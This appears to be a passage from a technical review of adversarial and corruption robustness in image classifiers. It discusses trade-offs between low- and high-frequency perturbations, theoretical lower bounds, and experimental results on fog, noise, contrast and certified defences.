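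The curve comes from the restriction to linear classifiers, not from the data, and a nonlinear classifier can do better than the curve allows. One such classifier answers +1 if the low number is exactly 3, −1 if it is exactly −3, and otherwise the sign of the high number. A high-band attack doesn't change the low number, so the classifier is right however large the attack is. A low-band attack doesn't change the high number, so the classifier is wrong only if the attack moves the low number to exactly the opposite value, a change of 6. With any low-band budget below 6, it therefore withstands attacks in either band, however large the high-band budget is. This includes budgets of 5 in both bands, which defeat every linear classifier.

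The rule checks for an exact value, but it can be loosened to allow some natural variation. If the low numbers of clean images vary by up to 0.5 around 3 and −3, and the high numbers by less than 1 around 1 and −1, the rule can accept any low number within 0.5 of the expected value. The low-band budget then has to stay below 5 instead of 6.

The conflict is unavoidable when the attacker's budgets are at least 6 in the low band and 2 in the high band. The attacker can turn $(3,1)$ into $(3,-1)$ by changing the high number, and $(-3,-1)$ into the same point by changing the low number. Any classifier gives $(3,-1)$ a single label, so it gets one of the classes wrong under attack. If the classes are equally common, this error is at least 50%.

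### Images that two classes can share

The argument about $(3,-1)$ works for any data. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) turns it into an exact formula for the lowest error any classifier can achieve under attack when two classes are equally common. The method pairs up images from opposite classes, allowing a pair only if permitted changes can turn both members into the same image. If the largest possible pairing covers 20% of each class, the lowest error is 10%, because a classifier must get one member of each pair wrong. The permitted changes can form almost any set, so the formula also covers an attacker who picks one band per image. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the calculation to more than two classes and uses a linear program to compute the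 lowest error for any finite dataset.

For one-band attacks with $\ell_2$ budgets $b_L$ and $b_H$, the condition on a pair is easy to state. Take a frog image $A$ and a truck image $B$ that differ in both bands. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the attacker can make them identical exactly when

$$\|A_L-B_L\|\le b_L\quad\text{and}\quad\|A_H-B_H\|\le b_H$$

The shared image is a hybrid with, for example, the frog's low frequencies and the truck's high frequencies. Changing the frog's high frequencies or the truck's low frequencies can produce it. If at least one of these changes exceeds its budget for every such pair in a dataset, those images create no conflict.

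Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in real datasets. On CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels differ by 0.212 in $\ell_\infty$ distance, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Perturbing both images until they met would take perturbations of at least 0.106, and the usual limit is 0.031. Yang and colleagues prove that such a gap guarantees that a perfect classifier exists. It labels each image by the nearest class, which works because a perturbation smaller than half the gap always leaves the image closer to its own class than to any other.

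Single-band perturbations within this $\ell_\infty$ limit are a subset of all those the limit allows, so the nearest-class rule withstands them in every band. On the images that Yang and colleagues measured, one rule can therefore resist small attacks in both the low and high bands without a trade-off. But the guarantee covers only images whose classes are separated in this way, and a rule based on distances to known images may do badly on new ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the errors of real robust networks to training methods that do not make the network smooth enough around the data or do not generalise well enough. The guarantee also holds only for changes up to 0.106, or about 27 of the 255 brightness steps, which thick fog can easily exceed.

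### The cost of ignoring a set of directions

Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, give a more specific argument for a conflict between bands. They compare ordinary norm-limited attacks, whose energy they find mostly at high frequencies, with attacks that alter an image's colours, which they associate with low frequencies. Joint adversarial training, in which one network trains on several kinds of attack, often improves robustness to one kind at the expense of another, and their theorem is meant to explain why.

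The theorem concerns the input gradient, here written $g$, and has three premises:

1. The loss is smooth, so that a small change $\delta$ alters it by about $\langle g,\delta\rangle$ (the pixel changes weighted by $g$), and an $\ell_2$ attack of size $\epsilon$ can raise it by about $\epsilon\|g\|$.
2. There is a direction $u$ in image space that matters for the task, and the loss has to respond to it by at least a fixed margin: $\langle g,u\rangle\ge C$.
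3. The direction $u$ lies partly in $V$, the set of directions in which small colour changes can move the image. It is neither wholly inside $V$ nor at right angles to it.

With only the second premise as a constraint, the shortest possible gradient points along $u$ and has length $C/\|u\|$. Now suppose the network must also be invariant to colour, meaning that small colour changes have no effect on its loss. The gradient then has to be at right angles to $V$, and only the part of $u$ outside $V$ helps it to reach the margin. The length of that part is $\text{dist}(u,V)$, the distance from $u$ to $V$. For the $\ell_2$ norm, the shortest gradient is now $C/\text{dist}(u,V)$, which is longer by a factor of

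$$\frac{\|u\|}{\text{dist}(u,V)}=\frac{1}{\sin\theta}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and $V$. The factor is 1.15 at 60 degrees and 2 at 30 degrees. At 30 degrees, then, a network that ignores colour changes has at least twice the minimum sensitivity to small $\ell_2$ attacks. Xie and colleagues prove a version of this for all $\ell_p$ norms with $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, which leaves out the $\ell_\infty$ norm used in some of their experiments.

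The proof does not depend on colour, and Xie and colleagues note that $V$ could describe other kinds of attack. A frequency band fits because the waves in it span such a set of directions. If $V$ is the low band, $\text{dist}(u,V)$ is the length of $u$'s high-frequency part, and the factor is one over the square root of the high band's share of $u$'s energy. The factor is 1.15 if that share is 75% and 2 if the share is 25%. In the two-band task, $u=(3,1)$ has 10% of its energy in the high band, so the factor is 3.16. A direct calculation agrees. A linear classifier with weights $(3,1)$ tolerates $\ell_2$ changes up to 3.16 in any direction, while one that uses only the high band tolerates changes up to 1.

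The result is a finite penalty, and a network with this penalty could still be accurate enough in both bands. Invariance would be impossible only if $u$ lay entirely inside $V$, which the third premise rules out.

Most tasks also need much less than exact invariance. Suppose the network keeps a fraction $k$ of the colour sensitivity that the shortest gradient would have. For the $\ell_2$ norm, the minimum gradient length then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(1-k)^2\cot^2\theta}$. At 30 degrees, halving the colour sensitivity increases this length by 32%, and removing it completely increases the length by 100%. At 60 degrees, the increases are 4% and 15%. Reducing colour sensitivity by only 10% at 30 degrees increases the length by about 1.5%.

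Xie and colleagues measure ordinary attacks and colour changes with the same norm, limiting the former to $\epsilon$ and the latter to $\eta$. If $\eta$ is no larger than $\epsilon$, every permitted colour change is also a permitted ordinary attack, so a network that withstands all the ordinary attacks also withstands the colour changes. The two goals can conflict only when $\eta$ is larger than $\epsilon$. Real colour attacks are large, but the first premise describes only small changes, so the theorem is least reliable for large colour changes, where a conflict would matter most.

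Colour is less closely tied to low frequencies than to $V$. Tinting a whole image evenly changes only its average colour, which is its zero-frequency component. But a filter that shifts reds one way and greens another affects red and green regions differently, so the perturbation has edges wherever the photograph does. Its spectrum may then closely resemble the photograph's, as it does for a contrast change.

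### Separate experts for separate attacks

Xie and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to give different attacks different parts of the network. Their defence, TaFD, groups attacks by their spectral statistics, such as the share of energy in the low, middle and high bands for brightness and for colour. A small classifier learns to predict the group from the image alone. At several points in the main network, layers use this prediction to weight the frequencies and to choose one of several convolutions, called experts. An ordinary convolution runs alongside each set of experts, and all images share the rest of the network. The main experiments use six groups for seven attacks, so nearly every attack has its own expert.

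The comparison on CIFAR-100, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in 100 classes, includes two other joint training methods, RAMP and MNG. RAMP was designed to balance attacks in several norms, and MNG learns to generate noise for training. The table gives accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack with the usual limit of 8/255 and under ACE, an attack that searches for a harmful colour filter. ResNet-34 is a convolutional network, and MobileViT-XS combines convolutions with a transformer, which lets distant parts of the image interact directly.

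| Method | ResNet-34, $\ell_\infty$ | ResNet-34, colour | MobileViT-XS, $\ell_\infty$ | MobileViT-XS, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% | 21.3% | 3.2% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% | 19.1% | 13.9% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% | 22.4% | 21.6% |

On ResNet-34, RAMP does as well against the $\ell_\infty$ attack as a specialist, a network trained on that attack alone, but it almost completely fails against the colour attack. MNG has the opposite weakness. TaFD is the best of the three against colour and has the highest average accuracy over all seven attacks (31.9%), but its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy is only a little over half the specialist's 25.5%, so splitting the network has not removed the trade-off between defending against $\ell_\infty$ and defending against colour.

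These figures don't establish an absolute loss, since the comparison has no undefended network. They also don't support the idea that the trade-off is unavoidable. A limit set by the images themselves would not change with the network, but MNG's $\ell_\infty$ accuracy rises from 4.7% to 19.1% with a change of architecture, and on MobileViT-XS, TaFD beats both rivals on both attacks. With ResNet-34 on Tiny-ImageNet, another collection of small photographs, MNG does better than TaFD, averaging 14.1% to TaFD's 12.2%.

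Five of the seven attacks are colour attacks, so the average score gives colour more than twice the weight of the norm-limited attacks. Xie and colleagues strengthened the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks to 100 steps for testing but left the colour attacks at their training settings, generally ten steps. Stronger colour attacks might lower all the colour scores.

Xie and colleagues removed the parts of TaFD one at a time. Removing the prediction of the attack group lowered the average on ResNet-34 from 31.9% to 26.0%. Removing the frequency step, which left only ordinary experts, lowered it to 29.4% but raised $\ell_\infty$ accuracy slightly, to 15.1%. Most of the benefit seems to come from treating images differently according to the kind of attack, and less from separating their frequencies. The nonlinear rule in the two-band task works similarly, by detecting which band has changed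 and relying on the other.

The theorem does not explain this benefit well. A network with experts still has only one input gradient at each image, so wherever its loss is smooth, the same minimum length applies to it as to any other network. The theorem also contains nothing about how a network should divide its parameters, although the abstract of *TaFD* describes the analysis as establishing "the necessity of decoupled optimization".

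A defence that depends on recognising the attack gives an attacker a second target. Xie and colleagues tested attacks designed to cause both a wrong label and a wrong group prediction, with full knowledge of the network. As they put more weight on causing a wrong group prediction, the group predictions became much less accurate, and for the $\ell_\infty$ attack they were almost always wrong. Yet final label accuracy did not fall for any of the seven attacks. They suggest that fooling the group classifier requires changing the perturbation's spectrum, which makes the perturbation less harmful, and that the two aims interfere during the search.

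If the aims interfere, however, the combined attack was a poor way to search for wrong labels. Its failure would then rule out one simple way of exploiting the switch between experts, but would be little evidence that better attacks would fail. An attacker could try each expert in turn, look for a perturbation that this expert mislabels, and add only as much change as is needed to send the image to that expert. The choice of expert is also a hard switch with no useful gradient, so the attacks had to use a smooth approximation of it.

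### Provable conflicts between perturbation types

An earlier result does prove a forced conflict, for artificial data. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, call two perturbation types mutually exclusive if no classifier's average error over the two is better than guessing. Their main example has two equally common classes, $y=\pm1$, and features of two kinds:

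$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p_0\\-y&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1),\quad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

The feature $x_0$ is strong evidence of the class. Each of the other features is almost pure noise, with a slight tilt towards the right answer. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=2$, the tilt $\eta$ is 0.02, yet the sign of the sum of these other features is correct 97.7% of the time.

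An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a limit of $2\eta$, or 0.04, can shift every weak feature enough to reverse its tilt, but can barely move $x_0$. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes to all features, so an $\ell_1$ attacker with a limit of 2 can reverse $x_0$ but not all the weak features, which would take a total of 400. A classifier that uses only $x_0$ therefore withstands the $\ell_\infty$ attacker, and one that uses only the sum of the weak features withstands the $\ell_1$ attacker.

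No classifier can withstand both the $\ell_\infty$ and the $\ell_1$ attack. After the $\ell_\infty$ attack, an example of class +1 has an $x_0$ typical of its own class and weak features typical of class −1. After the $\ell_1$ attack, an example of class −1 has exactly the same statistics. The classifier therefore labels the same share of both groups +1, which is correct for the first group and wrong for the second. The same holds with the classes exchanged. Its accuracies against these two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and its average error against the best possible attacks is at least 50%.

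Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for $\ell_\infty$ attacks combined with small rotations and translations, which they model as moving $x_0$ to one of $N$ positions. With 49 positions, $\alpha=2$ and at least 200 weak features, separate classifiers can keep the error against each attack below 10%, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

The first proof applies to frequency bands if $x_0$ is the strength of a low-frequency wave and the weak features are the strengths of many high-frequency waves. The proof requires only that each attack give one group of features the statistics of the other class without changing the second group. The two-band task has the same structure, so its conflict begins at budgets of 6 and 2, the sizes that reverse each number.

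In the artificial data, $x_0$ carries no information about the weak features once the class is known. In a photograph, coarse outlines and fine detail usually line up, so an attacker who imitates only the typical high frequencies of trucks may leave a mismatch that a classifier can detect. The budgets are also chosen to be just large enough for a reversal, which leaves open whether attacks of practical interest are that large. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that vulnerability is inevitable in practice. Fog and grain fit the artificial setting even less well, because they are not chosen to imitate another class.

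### Attacks that mix the bands

Both the two-band task and Tramèr and Boneh's first theorem assume that the attacker uses one type of perturbation per image, but a picture taken on a foggy night has both fog and grain. Tramèr and Boneh also study an attacker who can combine the two types, using a fraction $\beta$ of one budget and $1-\beta$ of the other. For linear classifiers and norm-limited attacks, they prove that this gives the attacker no advantage. The two perturbations' effects on a weighted sum add up, so a mixture never does more harm than the more harmful perturbation would with its full budget.

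Letting an attacker split a perturbation between the bands can make a great difference for classifiers in general, as the two-band task shows. The images $(3,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$ are 6 apart in the low band and 2 apart in the high band. To make them meet halfway, an attacker has to move each image by 3 in the low band and 1 in the high band. This uses $3/b_L$ of the low-band budget and $1/b_H$ of the high-band budget, so it is possible when the two fractions add up to no more than 1. This condition is equivalent to $(b_L-3)(b_H-1)\ge3$ with $b_L>3$ and $b_H>1$, and its boundary is the same trade-off curve as for linear classifiers.

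| What the attacker may do to one image | Budgets at which every classifier fails |
|---|---|
| Change one band only | $b_L\ge6$ and $b_H\ge2$ |
| Split the effort between the bands | $(b_L-3)(b_H-1)\ge3$, with $b_L>3$ and $b_H>1$ |
| Use the full budget in both bands | $b_L\ge3$ and $b_H\ge1$ |

With budgets of 5 in each band, the nonlinear rule withstands every one-band attack, but no classifier withstands an attacker who can divide the perturbation between the bands. The trade-off therefore applies only to linear classifiers under the first attacker, but is unavoidable for any classifier under the second, slightly stronger one. This is consistent with a result from Bhagoji and colleagues, who prove that linear classifiers are optimal for two classes of Gaussian data with opposite means and the same spread, provided the perturbation set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average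 of its members. The set of one-band changes is not convex, which allows nonlinear classifiers to do better.

Tramèr and Boneh find the same contrast in their artificial data with different settings. They construct a nonlinear classifier with at most 35% error against an attacker who picks either $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_1$ perturbations, and they prove that every classifier has at least 50% error against an attacker who mixes the two.

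On real images the effects were smaller. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 4/255 and $\ell_1$ attacks of size 2000/255. Networks trained against only one type of attack withstood it on 71.0% and 66.2% of images respectively, so a single network that matched them could have withstood both types on at most 66.2%. The best network trained on both reached 61.1%, and 58.0% against mixed attacks. It also reached 100% accuracy in training, which Tramèr and Boneh interpret as a wider gap between robustness on training images and on new ones. If they are right, the network could satisfy both requirements on its training images, and the shortfall comes from generalisation.

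Apparent robustness to two attacks also needs checking, because it can wrongly suggest that a trade-off between them is avoidable. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained network seemed to resist gradient-based $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to about half. The network had learned to ignore faint pixel values, which left the gradient at zero, so the gradient-based attacks had no direction to follow.

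Later training methods have continued to improve on the best measured results. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced multi steepest descent, which considers every perturbation type at each step of the attack and keeps whichever raises the loss most. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to a suitable mixture of experts. On CIFAR-100, it raised the share of images that withstood all three of the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks to 18.23%, from 15.21% with multi steepest descent, and also improved accuracy on clean images and under each attack separately. These experiments vary the norm and not the frequency band, but they show that the best result so far is weak evidence of the best possible one.

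## Noise, blur, fog and contrast: what defences gain and lose

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues reported in 2019 that Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training helped CIFAR-10 networks with noise and many kinds of blur but hurt them in fog and at low contrast. Yin and colleagues then proposed an explanation, that both methods teach a network to ignore high frequencies, where noise does most of its damage, and to rely more on low frequencies, where fog does most of its damage. They compared three copies of Wide ResNet-28-10, a convolutional network, with one trained normally, one with Gaussian augmentation and one with adversarial training.

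The table gives their accuracy on some of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, averaged over the five severities. The number in brackets is the drop in percentage points from the network's own accuracy on clean images.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% (28.5) | 92.3% (1.4) | 82.8% (4.5) |
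| Impulse noise | 54.3% (42.0) | 83.1% (10.6) | 68.8% (18.4) |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% (23.5) | 79.1% (14.6) | 82.1% (5.1) |
| Motion blur | 80.8% (15.5) | 77.2% (16.5) | 80.5% (6.8) |
| Brightness | 94.9% (1.3) | 92.4% (1.3) | 87.1% (0.2) |
| Fog | 90.0% (6.3) | 71.9% (21.8) | 72.6% (14.6) |
| Contrast | 82.3% (14.0) | 57.0% (36.7) | 77.0% (10.3) |

Gaussian augmentation almost eliminated the damage from shot noise, which closely resembles the noise in its training images, but it also lowered accuracy by 18 points in fog and by 25 at low contrast. Compared with Gaussian augmentation, adversarial training improved accuracy less on noise and more on Gaussian blur, and it lowered accuracy in fog by about as much.

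Fog and noise differ in many ways besides frequency, so Yin and colleagues also tested the networks with artificial noise confined to one band. When the noise contained only the nine lowest-frequency terms (up to one cycle per image), the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either defended network. With high-frequency noise, the defended networks did far better. Their heat maps showed the same pattern, with much lower error across the high frequencies but a smaller area of low error around the very lowest ones. Both defences therefore increased error at the lowest frequencies, even with a perturbation that shared nothing else with fog.

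### Allowing for accuracy on clean images

Yin and colleagues compared raw accuracies, which reflect the nine-point drop that adversarial training caused on clean images. The bracketed figures exclude this general drop.

The network trained with Gaussian augmentation still loses more accuracy than the ordinary network on both fog and contrast. Fog lowers its accuracy by 21.8 points, compared with 6.3 for the ordinary network, and low contrast lowers it by 36.7 points, compared with 14.0. The adversarially trained network's disadvantage in fog shrinks but remains, with a drop of 14.6 points. Its average disadvantage on contrast disappears, because low contrast lowers its accuracy by only 10.3 points. The same is true in relative terms, since the adversarially trained network loses 12% of its correct answers at low contrast and the ordinary network loses 15%.

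The ordinary network is still the better choice for low-contrast pictures, since it labels 82% of them correctly, compared with 77% for the adversarially trained one. But it does better because it is more accurate in general, not because adversarial training is especially weak at low contrast.

An average over five severities can hide a loss at the worst one. Yin and colleagues quote a result from Ford and colleagues in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. A nine-point difference on clean images is far too small to explain this 30-point drop. The two studies evidently used different networks, since Ford and colleagues' undefended network scored higher on the most severe contrast change than Yin and colleagues' did on average. The safest conclusion is that adversarial training caused no loss on moderate contrast changes in one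 experiment and a large loss on severe ones in another.

Brightness changes are also low-frequency, but they did little harm to any of the three networks. Gaussian augmentation left the damage at 1.3 points, and adversarial training reduced it to 0.2. The absolute losses under fog and contrast therefore do not extend to every low-frequency corruption.

### Filters at the input

If these losses come from relying on low frequencies, a network that receives only low frequencies should have them too. Yin and colleagues tested this by applying a fixed filter to the network's inputs during both training and testing. On CIFAR-10, a low-pass filter of width 15, which keeps frequencies up to seven cycles per image in each direction, raised accuracy on Gaussian blur from 73% to 89%. It lowered accuracy from 90% to 82% in fog and from 82% to 69% at low contrast. Clean accuracy fell by only four points,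 less than accuracy in fog or at low contrast.

The filter helped much less against noise. It raised accuracy on shot noise only from 68% to 74%, although it removes more than three quarters of the energy of noise with a flat spectrum. With Gaussian augmentation, accuracy was 92%, so the network trained on noisy images must have learned to do more than ignore high frequencies.

The experiment on ImageNet, with a network called ResNet-50, included the opposite filter.

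| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian augmentation | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

The high-pass filter raised accuracy in fog by about seven points and lowered it on Gaussian noise by five, while Gaussian augmentation had the opposite effects. On CIFAR-10, a high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, but much less on fog than on noise.

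The high-pass filter also removed much less than its name suggests. By Yin and colleagues' definition, a filter of width 223 keeps 223 by 223 of the 224 by 224 terms. It removes one row and one column of the transform, which contain the average brightness and the waves with exactly horizontal or vertical stripes, whether coarse or fine. Even a wave with only one cycle in each direction passes through unchanged. Accuracy on images with altered brightness hardly changed (69.8% without the filter and 69.2% with it), which counts against an obvious explanation for the improvement in fog, the removal of the average brightness. The experiment shows that a small change to the input can trade robustness to noise for robustness to fog, but it is weak evidence about the low band as a whole.

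### Other ways to favour low frequencies

Later work has found a similar trade-off without any noise in training. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested push-pull layers, which imitate a form of inhibition in biological vision, in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C. These layers raised average accuracy on noise from 51.5% to 65.5%, but accuracy fell from 70.8% to 64.9% in fog and from 53.8% to 49.7% at low contrast. Clean accuracy also fell by 2.2 points. Subtracting that drop leaves a loss of 3.7 points in fog and 1.9 at low contrast. The low-contrast loss is small enough that repeated training runs are needed to confirm it.

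Ranabhat and colleagues' own method trains the first layers to respond similarly to an image and to a low-pass filtered copy of it. Average accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.8% on blur but fell from 51.5% to 49.6% on noise, which suggests that favouring low frequencies is not enough to protect against noise. Nearly all of the drop on noise came from impulse noise, while accuracy on the other three kinds stayed within about a third of a point of the baseline. Fog accuracy fell by 1.9 points and contrast accuracy by 1.2, of which 0.6 points is the general loss of accuracy.

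*Frequency Regularization* (2025) gives a clearer counterexample. It finds that L2 regularisation, a common training method that penalises large weights, suppresses a network's high-frequency components. The regularised network did better than the baseline on low-resolution images, as expected if it depends less on fine detail. Under Gaussian noise, however, its accuracy fell faster than the baseline's. This is an absolute loss on noise in a network biased towards low frequencies, the opposite of what the simple frequency account predicts. One hypothesis is that the regularised network has fewer redundant features to fall back on when noise also disturbs the low frequencies.

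### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

A natural remedy for the loss in fog would be to add low-frequency noise to the training images. Yin and colleagues tried this with what they call fog noise:

$$\delta=\sum_{i,j}z_{i,j}U_{i,j},\qquad z_{i,j}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

The waves $U_{i,j}$ are the same as in the heat maps, and each $\sigma_{i,j}$ is chosen to match the typical strength of that wave in the fog corruption. The noise therefore has the same spectrum as fog, but each wave is drawn independently. If only frequency content mattered, training on this noise should have helped with fog.

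| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Training on noise with the same spectrum as fog lowered accuracy on fog at every severity, and the gap between this network and the ordinary one grew as the fog thickened. From the lightest fog to the heaviest, the ordinary network lost 22 points and the network trained on fog noise lost 45, so a general drop in accuracy cannot account for the result.

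The heat map of the network trained on fog noise improved at low frequencies, meaning that the network became less sensitive to single low-frequency waves. But it also became more vulnerable to a corruption made largely of such waves. A claim that a defence helps or harms "low-frequency robustness" could therefore be true for one of these tests and false for the other.

Yin and colleagues suggest that the cause is that photographs have weak high frequencies and strong low ones, so a network loses little by learning to ignore the high ones but more by ignoring the low ones. Another possible cause is that fog noise copies only the average strength of each wave in fog, and not the way the waves line up to form clouds or any relation between the fog and the picture behind it. Training on random low-frequency noise could then make a network rely less on smooth variation without teaching it anything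 about fog.

### More varied training images

Yin and colleagues tested training on a wider range of changes with AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations chosen automatically for accuracy on clean images. They removed its brightness and contrast operations because CIFAR-10-C tests those changes directly.

AutoAugment improved on ordinary training for all 15 corruptions except pixelation, where accuracy fell from 73% to 71%. Accuracy rose from 90% to 95% in fog, from 82% to 95% at low contrast and from 68% to 78% on shot noise. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, to 96.9%. The mean corruption error was 64, compared with 100 for ordinary training, 98 for Gaussian augmentation and 108 for adversarial training.

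This network is a counterexample to the claim that any gain on noise must reduce accuracy in fog. Some trade-off may still be unavoidable, since its 78% on shot noise is well short of the 92% that Gaussian augmentation achieved. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, where AutoAugment beat ordinary training on both Gaussian noise (58%) and fog (65%), but Gaussian augmentation reached 70% on the noise.

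Another experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests that more varied training could close part of this gap. For each corruption in the benchmark, they trained networks on all the others and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy was 90.6% in fog, 90.2% at low contrast and 93.4% on shot noise. These figures come from different networks, and the training sets included close relatives of the test corruptions, such as speckle noise for shot noise. Still, the networks tested on fog had trained on several kinds of noise and did no worse in fog than the ordinary network, which scored 90.0%.

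AutoAugment's heat map had the largest area of low and moderate error around the centre, but Yin and colleagues also found frequencies at which the network was less robust than the ordinary one. CIFAR-10-C mostly fails to detect these losses, and AutoAugment's results across its corruptions are gains of varying size with one small loss.

### Certified defences in fog

Certified defences come with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the prediction. The leading method for large networks, randomised smoothing, depends on Gaussian noise, so it is a natural place to look for the same weakness. A smoothed classifier adds many random samples of Gaussian noise to an image, lets an ordinary network label each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. If the top label has probability $p_A$ and the next has probability $p_B$, the prediction cannot change within an $\ell_2$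 distance of

$$\text{CR}=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, this certified radius is 0.32. In practice, the procedure estimates the probabilities from samples and uses cautious bounds for them.

The underlying network needs Gaussian augmentation, or it would label the noisy copies badly. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured how the average certified radius changes when the test images are already corrupted. A misclassified image counts as a radius of zero. They sorted the corruptions into high-frequency (noise, pixelation and JPEG compression), mid-frequency (blur and elastic stretching) and low-frequency (brightness, fog,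 frost, snow and contrast) groups.

Sun and colleagues found that the average guaranteed radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.461 for clean images, 0.435 for the high-frequency group and 0.301 for the low-frequency group. The low-frequency corruptions therefore reduced the radius by 35%, and on ImageNet they reduced it by 74%. These are losses of guaranteed radius, not of plain accuracy. SmoothAdv and MACER, which are more advanced methods for training smoothed classifiers, gave larger radii on clean images but had the same weakness at low frequencies.

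As in Yin and colleagues' results, the group average combines very different values for individual corruptions. The radius was 0.439 for changed brightness, almost as large as for clean images, but only 0.187 for fog and 0.137 for low contrast.

These results look more like an uneven gain than an absolute loss. Networks with ordinary training have no useful certified radius, so even the small radius in fog is an improvement. Sun and colleagues argue that the corruptions themselves are not too hard, because the best networks for corrupted images keep high accuracy on all three groups. But a network can label an image correctly without having a large certified radius around it. Halving the contrast halves the distance between any two images, and the certified regions of images with different labels cannot overlap, so the largest possible radii shrink with the contrast for any classifier. This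 limit may be far above the radii in the experiment, in which case it would explain little of the loss.

Sun and colleagues designed an augmentation method called FourierMix to widen the range of frequencies in training. It takes the Fourier transform of a training image, multiplies the amplitude of each wave by a random factor, and shifts each phase by a limited random angle. For CIFAR images, the largest change to an amplitude is between 20% and 60%, depending on a randomly chosen severity. Because the change is proportional to the amplitude, it disturbs every band to a similar degree relative to its normal strength. FourierMix then blends the result with a geometrically distorted copy of the image, repeats this to make three blends, and mixes them with the original. An additional loss term, hierarchical consistency regularisation (HCR), trains the network to give similar outputs for all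 the augmented and noisy versions of an image.

The table gives the average certified radius with and without these additions. The middle row for each dataset shows Gaussian augmentation with a simpler consistency term and no FourierMix.

| Dataset and training | Clean | High-frequency group | Middle group | Low-frequency group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian augmentation | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
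| CIFAR-10, with simple consistency | 0.535 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.346 |
| CIFAR-10, FourierMix and HCR | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian augmentation | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |
| ImageNet, with simple consistency | 0.736 | 0.581 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
| ImageNet, FourierMix and HCR | 0.750 | 0.567 | 0.387 | 0.239 |

On CIFAR-10, FourierMix with HCR increased the low-frequency radius by 28% and the high-frequency radius by 20%. More than half of the low-frequency gain came from the simple consistency term, which does not broaden the spectrum of the training images. On ImageNet, that term accounted for over three quarters of the gain, and FourierMix gave a slightly smaller high-frequency radius than simple consistency.

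With FourierMix, the difference in radius between the high- and low-frequency groups hardly changed on CIFAR-10 (from 0.134 to 0.137) and grew on ImageNet (from 0.230 to 0.328). But the low-frequency radius rose from 69% to 74% of the high-frequency radius on CIFAR-10, and from 40% to 42% on ImageNet. FourierMix improved results in every group but left most of the unevenness in place, and Sun and colleagues call closing the gap an open problem.

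In Sun and colleagues' experiments, adding AutoAugment to Gaussian augmentation without a consistency term increased the average radius on CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.372, but reduced it from 0.314 to 0.304 on a second benchmark with ten different corruptions. They attribute this to the overlap between AutoAugment's transformations and the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The differences are small and concern smoothed classifiers, so they do not overturn the earlier accuracy results, but they are a reason to test AutoAugment on more than one set of corruptions.

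### Coarse images first, noisy patches later

More recent work combines two training methods with opposite weaknesses. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the computation needed for DINOv2, a method that trains vision transformers on unlabelled images. For the first 75% of training, the network trains on images shrunk to half the usual width and height, which removes the fine detail. For the rest, it trains on full-resolution images, each with a square patch covered in random noise.

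The experiments tested the coarse-to-fine schedule, called a curriculum, first without the noisy patches and then with them. The main ones used 100 ImageNet classes and a linear classifier on top of the trained network.

| Test images | DINOv2 | Curriculum alone | Curriculum and noisy patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.6% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 29.6% | 57.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 44.4% | 41.9% | 44.4% |
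| Fog | 47.1% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
| Contrast | 51.5% | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| Pixelation | 51.8% | 50.5% | 49.2% |

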